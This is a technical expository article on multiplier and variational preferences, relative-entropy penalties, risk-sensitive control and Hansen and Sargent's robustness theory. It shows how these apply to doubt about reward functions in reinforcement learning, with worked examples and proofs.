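# Multiplier and variational preferences: robust choice with a penalty around a reference reward

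## The starting point: doubt about probabilities and doubt about rewards

Multiplier preferences and variational preferences are rules from economic theory for choosing under uncertainty. They describe a decision maker who has a best guess about the probabilities of events but does not fully trust it. This person imagines an opponent who can replace the best guess with a less favourable one, but who incurs a larger penalty the further the replacement is from the original. The decision maker then chooses the option that does best against that opponent. In multiplier preferences, which the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced, the penalty is relative entropy, a quantity from information theory. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, widened the family to variational preferences,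 which allow other convex penalties.

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Researchers in this field have since applied the same mathematics to a different doubt, about whether the reward is the right one.

### States, acts and expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice with a few standard parts, and Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, lays them out in the form that most of this literature uses. A state of the world is one way that the unknown facts might turn out. Exactly one state is the true one, and the decision maker has to choose before learning which. An act is an option, described by what it yields in each state. A utility function $u$ puts a number on each consequence. If $q(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, the expected utility of an act $f$ is

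$$V(f) = \sum_s q(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

Suppose that carrying an umbrella has utility 6 in any weather, while leaving it at home has utility 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 7, so it is the better choice. If the chance of rain is above 40%, carrying the umbrella is better.

The formula needs probabilities $q$, which are known for a fair roulette wheel but not for a horse race. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed inferring them from a person's bets. If the bets satisfy a short list of axioms, the person behaves as if they held a single set of probabilities and maximized expected utility. The most important axiom here is the sure-thing principle: when two acts pay the same in some event, the size of that common payment should not affect which act the person prefers.

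### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes bets on which many sensible people break Savage's axioms and, after reflection, still want to. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds exactly 50 of each colour. A bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns pays 100 dollars if correct and nothing if wrong. Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and likewise for black.

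No single probability fits these choices. Preferring red from Urn II implies that red in Urn I has a probability below one half, and preferring black from Urn II implies the same of black in Urn I, but the two probabilities must add up to one. Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the choices either, because every bet has the same two prizes, so the shape of the utility function does not affect the ranking.

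Ellsberg's other urn goes straight at the sure-thing principle. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

People typically prefer "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Yet the two pairs differ only in the yellow column, where both bets in each pair pay the same.

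Ellsberg called the missing factor ambiguity. Risk is uncertainty with probabilities the decision maker is willing to rely on, as with Urn II. Ambiguity concerns the amount, reliability and consistency of the information behind the probabilities. Someone can think red and black equally likely in Urn I and still put little faith in that judgement. In their chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent add misspecification, where the probability models under consideration are flawed in unknown ways.

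Laboratory work has largely confirmed Ellsberg's thought experiments. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, survey decades of it, including studies of business owners, actuaries and executives. One experiment varied the share of red balls from 20% to 50% and found the most violations at 33%, close to the share Ellsberg used. Aversion to ambiguity is common but not universal. It shrinks substantially when subjects price each bet separately rather than compare two side by side, and in several experiments people preferred ambiguity when the chance of winning was small.

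Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, objected in 1961 that this pattern is unreasonable. He argued that someone who prefers "red" to "black" and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" should also prefer a coin flip between the two favoured bets to a coin flip between the two rejected ones. But each coin flip gives exactly a 50% chance of the prize, whatever the urn contains. The reply is that mixing changes what is being judged. "Black" and "red or yellow" are both ambiguous bets, but they win in opposite states, so a coin flip between them cancels the ambiguity. A person who dislikes ambiguity has good reason to value that hedge, and no reason to assume that preferences between unmixed bets will hold once the bets are mixed.

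### The worst case over a set

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, turned this reply into a theory. Their decision maker has too little information to settle on one distribution and so keeps a whole set $C$ of them, and values each act by its lowest expected utility over the set:

$$V(f) = \min_{p \in C} \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

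This is maxmin expected utility. The theorem shows that a person ranks acts this way exactly when their preferences satisfy a list of axioms, two of which are distinctive. Under certainty independence, mixing each of two acts with the same third act is guaranteed to preserve the preference between them only when the third act is constant across states and so provides no hedge. Under uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either.

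The rule reproduces Ellsberg's choices. Machina and Siniscalchi calculate that if the prize has utility 1 and every composition of the 60 unknown balls is allowed, "red" is worth 1/3, "black" 0, "red or yellow" 1/3 and "black or yellow" 2/3. Oddly, "red or yellow" is worth no more than "red" alone, although it also wins when a yellow ball is drawn. This is because the rule values it using only the composition in which all 60 unknown balls are black.

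Suppose a trustworthy witness reports that the urn contains between 25 and 35 black balls. The worst case for a bet on black is then 25 in 90, about 28%, so the maxmin decision maker prefers it to a lottery ticket with a known 25% chance of the same prize. If we add one more distribution to the set, with no black balls, the value of the bet falls to zero and the decision maker chooses the ticket. This happens whether the decision maker finds the new composition nearly as plausible as the others or barely conceivable, because the maxmin rule doesn't weight the distributions in the set by plausibility.

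Ellsberg had anticipated this, arguing that going by the worst case alone would ignore probability judgements for which there is evidence. He proposed giving weight $\rho$ to the expected utility under the best estimate and weight $1-\rho$ to the worst expected utility over the reasonable distributions, where $\rho$ expresses confidence in the estimate. With a prize worth 6 and $\rho = 1/4$, "red" scores 2 and "black" scores 0.5. Raising $\rho$ to 3/4 increases the score of "black" to 1.5. This proposal already includes a reference distribution and a weight for how far to trust it. But it still depends on a hard boundary around the "reasonable" distributions, and the worst distribution inside that boundary gets the full weight $1-\rho$ however far-fetched it is. Penalizing far-fetched distributions more than near ones requires a measure of distance.

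### Measuring distance: KL divergence

The usual choice is relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a distribution $p$ and a reference $q$ it is the expected log ratio of the two, with the expectation taken under $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

Suppose the reference is a fair coin and the alternative is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, the divergence is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.5)$, or 0.529 minus 0.161, which is about 0.37. It would be zero if the coins were identical. It is not strictly a distance, because swapping the two coins gives about 0.51.

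The divergence depends heavily on which outcomes are rare under the reference. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, a lecture in computational economics, computes it for the same 90% coin against a reference that gives heads only a 1% chance, and the result is 3.82, ten times as much. The divergence is infinite if the reference gives heads no chance. By contrast, a coin that always lands heads diverges from a fair one by only $\log 2$, about 0.69, even though it rules out tails. An opponent penalized by KL divergence can therefore assign zero probability to an outcome that is possible under the reference and incur only a finite penalty, but can never add an outcome to which the reference gives zero probability.

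### When the unknown is the reward

A reinforcement learning system takes an action in each situation it meets, receives a reward and moves on to another situation. (Researchers also call these situations "states", a word that has a different meaning in decision theory.) *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) uses the standard definitions, in which the reward function gives a number for each situation and action, and a policy maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. The return of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

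All this assumes that the reward function is correct. Developers of language models often learn one from data or use another language model as a judge, and both methods give only an approximation. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents the resulting doubt as a probability distribution over reward functions.

Doubt about rewards fits easily into Ellsberg's setting. Call the reward functions that might be right the candidate rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and let the state of the world be which candidate is right. A policy $\pi$ has a return $V(\pi, r_i)$ under each candidate. This gives one payoff per state, so the policy is an act. Statisticians have long worked in a similar way. Hansen and Sargent treat an unknown parameter as the state and let utility depend on it directly.

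Suppose there are two actions and two candidate rewards, where $r_1$ gives 1 per step for the first action and nothing for the second, and $r_2$ does the opposite. A policy that plays the first action with probability $x$ has a worst-case return of $\min\{x, 1-x\}/(1-\gamma)$. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives the same expression in an example with uncertain rewards. The best choice is to play each action with probability $1/2$, which is the same hedge as in the urn example. Always playing one action is like betting on black, while the even mixture has the same return whichever candidate is right.

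Under expected utility, by contrast, the best policy plays the first action every time if $r_1$ has probability 60%. Return is a weighted sum of rewards, so averaging a policy's return over the candidates with probabilities $q_i$ gives its return under the single averaged reward $\sum_i q_i r_i$. As long as the system learns nothing along the way about which candidate is right, doubt about the reward affects its behaviour only through that average. For the doubt to have any further effect, the decision rule has to depart from plain expected utility, as maxmin and the penalized rules do.

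The economists wrote about probabilities, however, and others later applied their results to rewards. The results fit rewards less well in at least two ways. One is that Savage's method of inferring probabilities relies on bets that are eventually settled, as a bet on the urn is when someone draws a ball. A bet on which reward function is right may never be settled, because the answer may never be revealed.

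The other difficulty is that two candidate rewards share no natural scale, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms yield one utility function that applies in every state. If we multiply $r_2$ by ten in the example above, the ranking of policies under $r_2$ doesn't change, but the maxmin policy now plays the first action ten times in eleven instead of half the time. Whoever writes down the candidate rewards therefore also sets their relative scale, intentionally or not.

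### Three references and two penalties

The word "reference" has three meanings in this literature. It can mean a distribution $q$ over states or candidate rewards, which gives best-guess probabilities that are not fully trusted. It can mean a single reward function $r$, the best guess at the right one, with other reward functions around it. Or it can mean a policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that the system is penalized for departing from. KL divergence applies directly to the distribution and to the policy, since a policy assigns probabilities to actions. A reward function is not a probability distribution, so a penalty for departing from a reference reward needs another measure of distance.

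A KL penalty, in turn, can fall on either of two parties. In multiplier preferences the imagined opponent pays it:

$$\min_p \Big\{ \sum_i p_i\,V(\pi, r_i) + \theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \Big\}.$$

In KL-regularized reinforcement learning the agent pays it, out of its own return:

$$\max_\pi \big\{ V(\pi, r) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \big\}.$$

The two terms look alike, and raising either weight keeps the opponent or the agent close to a reference, but the weights express opposite attitudes. A high $\theta$ restricts the opponent and expresses trust in the best guess. As $\theta$ grows without limit, the rule becomes ordinary expected utility. A high $\beta$ restricts the agent and expresses doubt about the reward, and setting $\beta$ to zero gives ordinary reward maximization.

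Both penalties can appear in one method. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), on training language models from human feedback, applies one KL penalty to an adversary that shifts the reward distribution for each response and another to a policy that moves away from its reference. The paper uses $\beta$ for both coefficients and notes that they "play distinct roles and need not coincide", but sets them equal for simplicity.

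## 1970s to 1990s: exponential utility turns out to be a penalized worst case

The formula behind multiplier preferences comes from control engineering, where it began as a way to describe aversion to risk. Control engineers steer systems, such as aircraft or factories, that random disturbances push off course. They usually choose the controls that minimize the expected total cost. In the early 1970s, researchers began to replace expected cost with an exponential criterion that counts large costs more heavily. They then found that the same controls are optimal in a game against an opponent who is penalized for interfering with the system.

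### Risk-sensitive control

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, worked with the same model of situations, actions and rewards that reinforcement learning uses. Instead of the expected reward, they maximized its certain equivalent, the sure amount that the decision maker would accept in exchange for the uncertain total. They also assumed constant risk sensitivity, which means that adding the same amount to every outcome raises the certain equivalent by exactly that amount. Exponential utility has this property. For an uncertain payoff $u$ with distribution $q$, it gives the certain equivalent

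$$-\theta \log \mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-u/\theta}\big],$$

where a smaller $\theta$ means more aversion to risk. A coin flip between 0 and 10 has a certain equivalent of about 3.8 when $\theta = 10$ and about 1.4 when $\theta = 2$. If we add 100 to both outcomes, the first figure becomes 103.8.

Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, applied an exponential criterion to linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. In the ordinary version of this problem, the amount of noise has no effect on the best controls, a property engineers call certainty equivalence. Jacobson found that this property fails under the exponential criterion.

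A one-step example shows why. A system is at distance $x$ from its target. The controller applies a correction $a$, then noise $w$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ moves the system again, and the cost is $\tfrac12 a^2 + \tfrac12 (x+a+w)^2$. To minimize the expected cost, the controller should correct half the error, $a = -x/2$, whatever the variance. Under the exponential criterion the best correction is

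$$a = -\frac{\theta}{2\theta - \sigma^2}\,x.$$

This is half the error when there is no noise, two thirds of it when $\sigma^2 = \theta/2$, and nearly all of it as $\sigma^2$ approaches $\theta$.

The best correction is exactly the same if an opponent replaces the noise and chooses $w$ to maximize the cost minus a penalty of $\theta w^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Jacobson proved an equivalence of this kind for whole sequences of controls. A risk-averse controller acts like a player in a noncooperative game, and a risk-seeking controller acts like one in a cooperative game, where the disturbance helps.

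The example also breaks down when $\sigma^2$ is at least $\theta$. The expected exponential is then infinite whatever the controller does, because the opponent gains more from a larger disturbance than it loses to the penalty. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) therefore allows for a lower limit on $\theta$, below which no control achieves a finite value. This problem cannot arise with finitely many states and finite payoffs.

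Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, generalized Jacobson's work and showed that a modified form of certainty equivalence still holds. His solution also covered controllers that cannot observe the state directly. James, Baras and Elliott (1994), in *Risk-Sensitive Control and Dynamic Games for Partially Observed Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, extended the connection with games to nonlinear systems. They found that the risk-sensitive problem becomes a game without randomness as the noise shrinks, and the ordinary expected-cost problem as the aversion to risk shrinks.

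The opponent in these games disturbs the system directly, while the opponent in multiplier preferences changes probabilities, but the two are equivalent when the noise is Gaussian. *Minimax LQG Control* (Petersen, 2006) includes a short proof that shifting the mean of a standard Gaussian by $w$ gives a KL divergence of $w^2/2$. With variance $\sigma^2$, the divergence is $w^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so the penalty in the one-step game is $\theta$ times the KL divergence between the shifted noise and the original. The result also holds well beyond Gaussian noise, through a duality between KL divergence and a quantity called free energy. *Connections between stochastic control and dynamic games* (Dai Pra, Meneghini and Runggaldier, 1996) used this duality to link stochastic control problems to games.

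### The formula and its proof

Suppose there are finitely many states, with reference distribution $q$ and payoffs $u(s)$. For any $\theta > 0$,

$$\min_p \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_p[u] + \theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \Big\} = -\theta \log \sum_s q(s)\,e^{-u(s)/\theta}.$$

The left side is the value that multiplier preferences assign to an option, and the right side is its certain equivalent under exponential utility, computed as if $q$ were correct. Petersen proves the general version, and the argument for finitely many states takes four steps.

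1. Write $Z$ for the sum on the right, and define the tilted distribution
$$p^*(s) = \frac{q(s)\,e^{-u(s)/\theta}}{Z}.$$
It multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows as the payoff falls, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one.

2. Take logarithms and solve for the payoff. In every state with $q(s) > 0$,
$$u(s) = -\theta \log Z - \theta \log \frac{p^*(s)}{q(s)}.$$

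3. Let $p$ be any distribution that gives zero probability to the states where $q$ does. (For any other $p$ the divergence is infinite, so it cannot be the minimum.) Substituting for $u(s)$ gives
$$\mathbb{E}_p[u] + \theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = -\theta\log Z + \theta\sum_s p(s)\left[\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)} - \log\frac{p^*(s)}{q(s)}\right].$$
The two terms in $q$ cancel, and what remains is
$$-\theta \log Z + \theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

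4. The first term does not depend on $p$. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when $p = p^*$. To see this, set $t = p(s)/p^*(s)$ and use the inequality $t\log t \ge t - 1$, which is an equality only at $t = 1$. Averaging both sides under $p^*$ gives $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*) \ge 0$. The minimum is therefore $-\theta\log Z$, and the opponent reaches it by choosing $p^*$.

The tilted distribution depends on the option under evaluation, because the opponent moves probability towards the states that are bad for that option. It is therefore not a single revised belief that the decision maker applies to every option. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the distribution, because the resulting common factor cancels when we divide by $Z$.

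Because the right-hand side is a minimum, the formula also gives a guarantee. For every distribution $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge -\theta\log Z - \theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

In *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control*, Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000) base their case for exponential criteria on this inequality, which they write in terms of costs. An engineer can compute $\theta\log Z$ from the reference model alone. If the reference model is wrong, the expected payoff may be lower than this value, but by at most $\theta$ times the divergence of the true model from the reference, a bound that does not hold for a plain expected value under $q$.

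The mathematics is consistent with two different reasons for using the criterion. Hansen and colleagues point out that a risk-sensitive decision maker, who trusts the model but has a stronger dislike of risk, makes the same decisions as a robust one, who keeps ordinary preferences but doubts the model. The choice of $\theta$ depends on the interpretation. For the risk-sensitive decision maker, it describes a taste for gambles. For the robust one, it should depend on how good the evidence for the model is, and better evidence would justify a higher value.

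### From the average to the worst case

To see how the value approaches the ordinary mean as $\theta$ grows, expand the exponential in powers of $1/\theta$:

$$Z = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[u]}{\theta} + \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[u^2]}{2\theta^2} - \cdots$$

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $-\theta$ gives

$$-\theta\log Z = \mathbb{E}_q[u] - \frac{\mathrm{Var}_q(u)}{2\theta} + \cdots,$$

where the remaining terms shrink at least as fast as $1/\theta^2$. A decision maker with a high $\theta$ therefore behaves much like someone who subtracts a small multiple of the variance from the mean. If $u$ is Gaussian under $q$, there are no remaining terms and the expression is exact.

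At the other extreme, let $u_{\min}$ be the lowest payoff among states with positive reference probability, and let $q_{\min}$ be the reference probability of a state where it occurs. The value can never fall below $u_{\min}$, since no average of payoffs is lower and the penalty is never negative. The opponent can also put all the probability on that one state, which has a KL divergence of $\log(1/q_{\min})$. So

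$$u_{\min} \;\le\; -\theta\log Z \;\le\; u_{\min} + \theta\log\frac{1}{q_{\min}}.$$

As $\theta$ falls to zero, the two bounds meet and the value becomes the worst case over the states with positive probability under $q$. For intermediate values of $\theta$, a bad state counts for more when its payoff is lower or its reference probability is higher.

### Two plans and two candidate rewards

Suppose a designer has two candidate rewards, $r_1$ with reference probability 0.9 and $r_2$ with reference probability 0.1. Plan A returns 10 if $r_1$ is right and $-20$ if $r_2$ is right. Plan B returns 5 if $r_1$ is right and 4 if $r_2$ is right.

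A has the higher expected value ($0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$ against $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 4 = 4.9$), but B is better by the hard worst case (4 against $-20$).

At $\theta = 20$, the formula for plan A gives

$$Z = 0.9\,e^{-0.5} + 0.1\,e^{1} \approx 0.546 + 0.272 = 0.818,$$

and $-20\log 0.818$ is about 4.0. The opponent's probability for $r_2$ is $0.272/0.818$, or 33%. At those odds A's expected return is almost exactly zero, so nearly all of the 4.0 is the opponent's penalty. For plan B, $Z$ is about 0.783 and the value is about 4.9, so the decision maker chooses B.

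| $\theta$ | Opponent's probability for $r_2$ when judging A | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without limit | 10% | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 13% | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| 26 | 26% | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 33% | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 69% | −0.7 | 4.9 |
| 1 | Almost 100% | −17.7 | 4.8 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | −20 | 4 |

The choice switches from A to B at a $\theta$ of about 26. The value of B barely changes over most of the table, because its two returns are so close that the opponent gains little by changing the odds. At $\theta = 26$ the opponent raises the probability of $r_2$ from 10% to only 10.4% for B, but to 26% for A.

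An ordinary expected-value maximizer would switch to B when the probability of $r_2$ reaches about 17%, not 26%, because the two expected returns are equal there. The penalized rule switches later because it adds the opponent's penalty back in. At $\theta = 26$, A's expected return under the tilted distribution is 2.2 and the penalty is 2.7, for a total of 4.9.

At that same $\theta$, a policy that flips a fair coin between the plans has a penalized value of about 5.5, which is higher than that of either plan. Its return is 7.5 under $r_1$ and $-8$ under $r_2$. Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion axiom describes this kind of hedging. A system that can mix its plans therefore need not switch from A to B at a single value of $\theta$.

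A's returns have a variance of 81, so at $\theta = 20$ the variance approximation gives A a value of $7 - 81/40$, or about 5.0, and wrongly ranks it above B. It puts the switch between A and B at a $\theta$ of about 19. Variance treats spread above and below the mean alike, but most of A's spread comes from one rare, large loss, which the exponential formula weights more heavily. Doubt about a reward may often produce this pattern, where a plan does well under the favoured candidate and terribly under an unlikely one.

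If the right probability for $r_2$ in this example is 20% instead of 10%, the KL divergence from the reference is about 0.044, which gives a penalty of 0.9 at $\theta = 20$. The formula then guarantees an expected return of at least 3.1 from A and 4.0 from B, and the actual expected returns are 4.0 and 4.8.

These values of $\theta$ have meaning only relative to the scale of the returns. As Strzalecki shows, multiplying every utility by ten describes the same preferences only if $\theta$ is also multiplied by ten. The switch would then come at a $\theta$ of about 260.

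### States the reference rules out

A state with zero reference probability has no effect on the choice, even if $\theta$ is tiny and the payoff there is catastrophic. The opponent would incur an infinite penalty for giving it any probability, and in the exponential formula the state's term in $Z$ is multiplied by zero.

Suppose a third candidate reward, $r_3$, gives plan B a return of $-100$. If $r_3$ has zero reference probability, B keeps the values in the table. If $r_3$ has a reference probability of one in a million, B's value falls by less than 0.01 at $\theta = 20$, but it drops from 4.9 to about $-31$ at $\theta = 5$, because the opponent then puts almost all the probability on $r_3$. A designer who wants protection against $r_3$ must therefore give it some probability in the reference, and the amount of protection depends on $\theta$.

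Dupuis and colleagues describe a practical case of this restriction, in which a system's state has both a drift and continuous random noise. Two such models with different noise levels give zero probability to each other's paths, so their KL divergence is infinite. The opponent can therefore change the drift but not the noise level. A controller built on such a reference has no protection against a wrong estimate of the noise level, which is often hard to measure, and lowering $\theta$ does not help. Their remedy is to replace the reference with a broader one that makes the divergence finite.

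Hansen and colleagues see some merit in the restriction, because the remaining models are hard to distinguish from the reference with a finite amount of data. A careful statistician could still be making these errors. This defence works less well for rewards. A badly wrong noise level would soon show up in data on how a system moves, but there may be no comparable data to show that a reward function is wrong. If the right reward is missing from the designer's list, as can happen with a small ensemble of learned reward models, its reference probability is zero only because nobody thought of it.

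## 1995 to 2008: Hansen and Sargent's multiplier and constraint preferences

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought this mathematics into economics. In 1995 they extended risk-sensitive control to problems in which the decision maker discounts the future, as economists usually assume. Over the next decade, they and their co-authors developed it into a theory of how people decide when they distrust their own model. Hansen and Sargent (2007) presented the theory in the book *Robustness*.

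### Agents who share the economist's doubts

Most macroeconomic models of the time assumed rational expectations, which means that the households and firms in a model know the probabilities it implies. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, point out that economists who test their models against rival specifications often cannot tell which is right, yet the people inside the models have no such doubts. The usual defence, that people would eventually notice any gap between their beliefs and the facts, assumes an endless history of observations, while an economist may have only fifty years of quarterly data. Anderson and colleagues give their agents the same short record, so that they too have trouble telling models apart.

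Such an agent starts with one fully specified model, called the approximating model, which serves as the reference distribution $q$. The agent doesn't specify the alternatives, because a malevolent second player produces them by distorting the approximating model. The agent then looks for a decision that performs well under these distortions. Hansen and colleagues treat the second player as a tool for finding where a decision is fragile, and the agent need not believe that nature is hostile.

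Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin theory also has a set of distributions, but an economist who applies it has to decide what belongs in the set. Hansen and Sargent's approach needs only the reference model and one number.

### A price or a budget

That number can be a price or a budget. Multiplier preferences set a price, $\theta$ per unit of KL divergence. Under constraint preferences, the opponent pays nothing but has to stay within a divergence of $\eta$ from the reference. A plan with returns $u$ then has the value

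$$V_u(\theta) = \min_p \big\{ \mathbb{E}_p[u] + \theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \big\} \quad\text{or}\quad K_u(\eta) = \min_{\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\,\le\,\eta} \mathbb{E}_p[u].$$

The second rule is maxmin expected utility over the set of all distributions close enough to $q$. With natural logarithms, $\eta$ is measured in nats.

In the earlier example, plan A returns 10 under $r_1$ and $-20$ under $r_2$, plan B returns 5 and 4, and $r_2$ has a reference probability of 10%. Both plans do worse under $r_2$, so an opponent with a budget uses all of it to raise the probability of $r_2$, and reaches the same probability for both plans. The decision maker compares the plans' expected returns at that probability. The expected returns are equal when the probability of $r_2$ is 17.2%, which is about 0.0245 nats from the reference, so the decision maker chooses A if the budget is smaller than this distance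 and B if it is larger.

An opponent who pays a price, by contrast, distorts the odds far more against A than against B.

| | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence the opponent buys at a price of $\theta = 26$ | 0.10 nats | 0.00007 nats |
| Price at which the opponent would buy exactly 0.0245 nats | 48 | 1.6 |

QuantEcon notes that, in general, fixing the limit on divergence implies a different penalty weight for each plan, and fixing the penalty weight implies a different amount of divergence for each plan.

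The two rules also respond differently to scale. If we multiply every return by ten, the switch under a budget still comes at 0.0245 nats, whereas $\theta$ has to rise tenfold to leave choices unchanged. A designer who has no natural unit for reward may therefore find a budget easier to state. (It does not help with the relative scale of two candidate rewards, which affects both rules.)

For small risks, constraint preferences subtract roughly $\sqrt{2\eta\,\mathrm{Var}_q(u)}$ from the expected return, while multiplier preferences subtract $\mathrm{Var}_q(u)/2\theta$. Halving a small exposure halves the first deduction but quarters the second. A decision maker with constraint preferences therefore remains noticeably averse to even very small bets. In QuantEcon's plots, this aversion appears as a kink in the indifference curves where a plan pays the same in every state.

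### How the two problems match

Despite these differences, the two problems are closely linked. Let $V(\theta)$ and $K(\eta)$ be the values of the best available plan under each rule. Hansen and colleagues show that, under conditions discussed below,

$$V(\theta) = \min_{\eta \ge 0}\,\{K(\eta) + \theta\eta\}, \qquad K(\eta) = \max_{\theta \ge 0}\,\{V(\theta) - \theta\eta\}.$$

Mathematicians call this a Legendre pair. In the first formula, for a single plan, the opponent chooses how much divergence to use, then uses it in the most harmful way. The opponent's best amount is the one at which the extra harm from a little more divergence would just equal the extra penalty. The second formula starts from a limit on divergence and finds the penalty rate at which the opponent would choose exactly that much.

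When there are several plans, the second formula still holds, but the first holds only if it doesn't matter whether the decision maker or the opponent moves first. In the example, this is true if the decision maker can randomize between plans. At $\theta = 26$, the best policy is to choose A with a probability of about 53%. The opponent responds by raising the probability of $r_2$ to 17.2%, which uses 0.0245 nats, and the policy's penalized value is about 5.5. With a budget of 0.0245 nats, the best value is 4.83. Adding the penalty of $26 \times 0.0245$, or 0.64, gives about 5.5 again.

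The 53% mixture is optimal under both rules, but the rules rank the other options differently. The budget rule gives A, B and every mixture of them the same value, 4.83. The multiplier rule gives A and B only 4.9, well below the mixture. Multipliers and budgets also don't match one-to-one, which Hansen and colleagues warn can happen. Every multiplier between about 1.6 and 48 corresponds to the same budget of 0.0245 nats, although each leads to a different mixture.

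If the decision maker cannot mix, the match between penalty and budget can fail altogether. At $\theta = 30$, the penalty rule favours A, with a value of 5.2 against 4.9 for B, and the opponent uses 0.073 nats against A. But with a budget of 0.073 nats, A is worth only 3.0 and B is worth 4.8. Replacing a penalty with a seemingly equivalent budget may therefore change the decision.

### Decisions over time

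Discounting complicates the exponential formula. If we apply it once to the whole discounted total, returns $t$ periods ahead are scaled down by $\gamma^t$, which has the same effect as raising $\theta$ to $\theta/\gamma^t$. The decision maker would become less and less cautious as time passed, merely because of the date. Hansen and Sargent's 1995 solution was to apply the formula one period at a time. In the version from Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, the value of being in situation $x$ satisfies

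$$W(x) = \max_a \Big\{ U(x,a) + \min_p \big( \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_p[W(x')] + \theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \big) \Big\},$$

where $U$ is the current return, $x'$ is the next situation and $q$ is its distribution under the approximating model. An equation of this kind, which defines today's value in terms of tomorrow's, is called a Bellman equation. By the exponential formula, the inner minimum equals $-\theta\log\mathbb{E}_q[e^{-\gamma W(x')/\theta}]$. The opponent therefore drops out of the calculation, and what remains is an ordinary problem for one risk-sensitive decision maker.

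Hansen and colleagues work mainly in continuous time, where the opponent's move is easier to see. Suppose the state $x$ drifts at rate $\mu$ and random noise of size $\sigma$ also moves it. The opponent adds an extra drift $\sigma h$, hidden in the noise, and pays $\theta h^2/2$ per unit of time. With discount rate $\delta$, the Bellman equation is

$$\delta V(x) = \max_a \min_h \Big\{ U(x,a) + \tfrac{\theta}{2}h^2 + (\mu + \sigma h)V'(x) + \tfrac12\sigma^2 V''(x) \Big\}.$$

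The opponent's best choice is $h = -\sigma V'(x)/\theta$, which pushes the system towards states with lower value. The push is stronger where there is more noise or where the value changes steeply. Substituting this choice back leaves a deduction of $\sigma^2V'(x)^2/2\theta$, which is the local variance of the future value divided by $2\theta$.

Hansen and colleagues also discount the divergence. Without discounting, a finite total divergence would force the opponent's distortions to fade, and long-run averages would match those under the reference. Discounting allows the reference model to stay wrong forever. An infinite record would reveal the error, but a decision maker who discounts the future cannot wait for one.

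#### The after-the-fact Bayesian

If the order of moves makes no difference, the robust decision is also optimal for an ordinary Bayesian who fully believes the opponent's final distribution. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, use this to simplify problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The decision maker can first plan as if the future were known, exactly as someone without doubts would, and then insert forecasts from the distorted model, which account for all the caution.

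In the two-plan example, a Bayesian who gives $r_2$ a probability of 17.2% is indifferent between A and B, so the 53% mixture is optimal for that person. But this Bayesian interpretation again requires mixing. If the decision maker must pick one plan, the multiplier rule selects B at $\theta = 20$, where the opponent raises the probability of $r_2$ only to 10.5%, and a Bayesian with that belief would choose A.

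### The breakdown value

In the one-step control example, a control could achieve a finite value only if $\theta$ was above the variance of the noise. Over many periods, this lower limit can be much higher because a disturbance in one period also affects the system in later periods.

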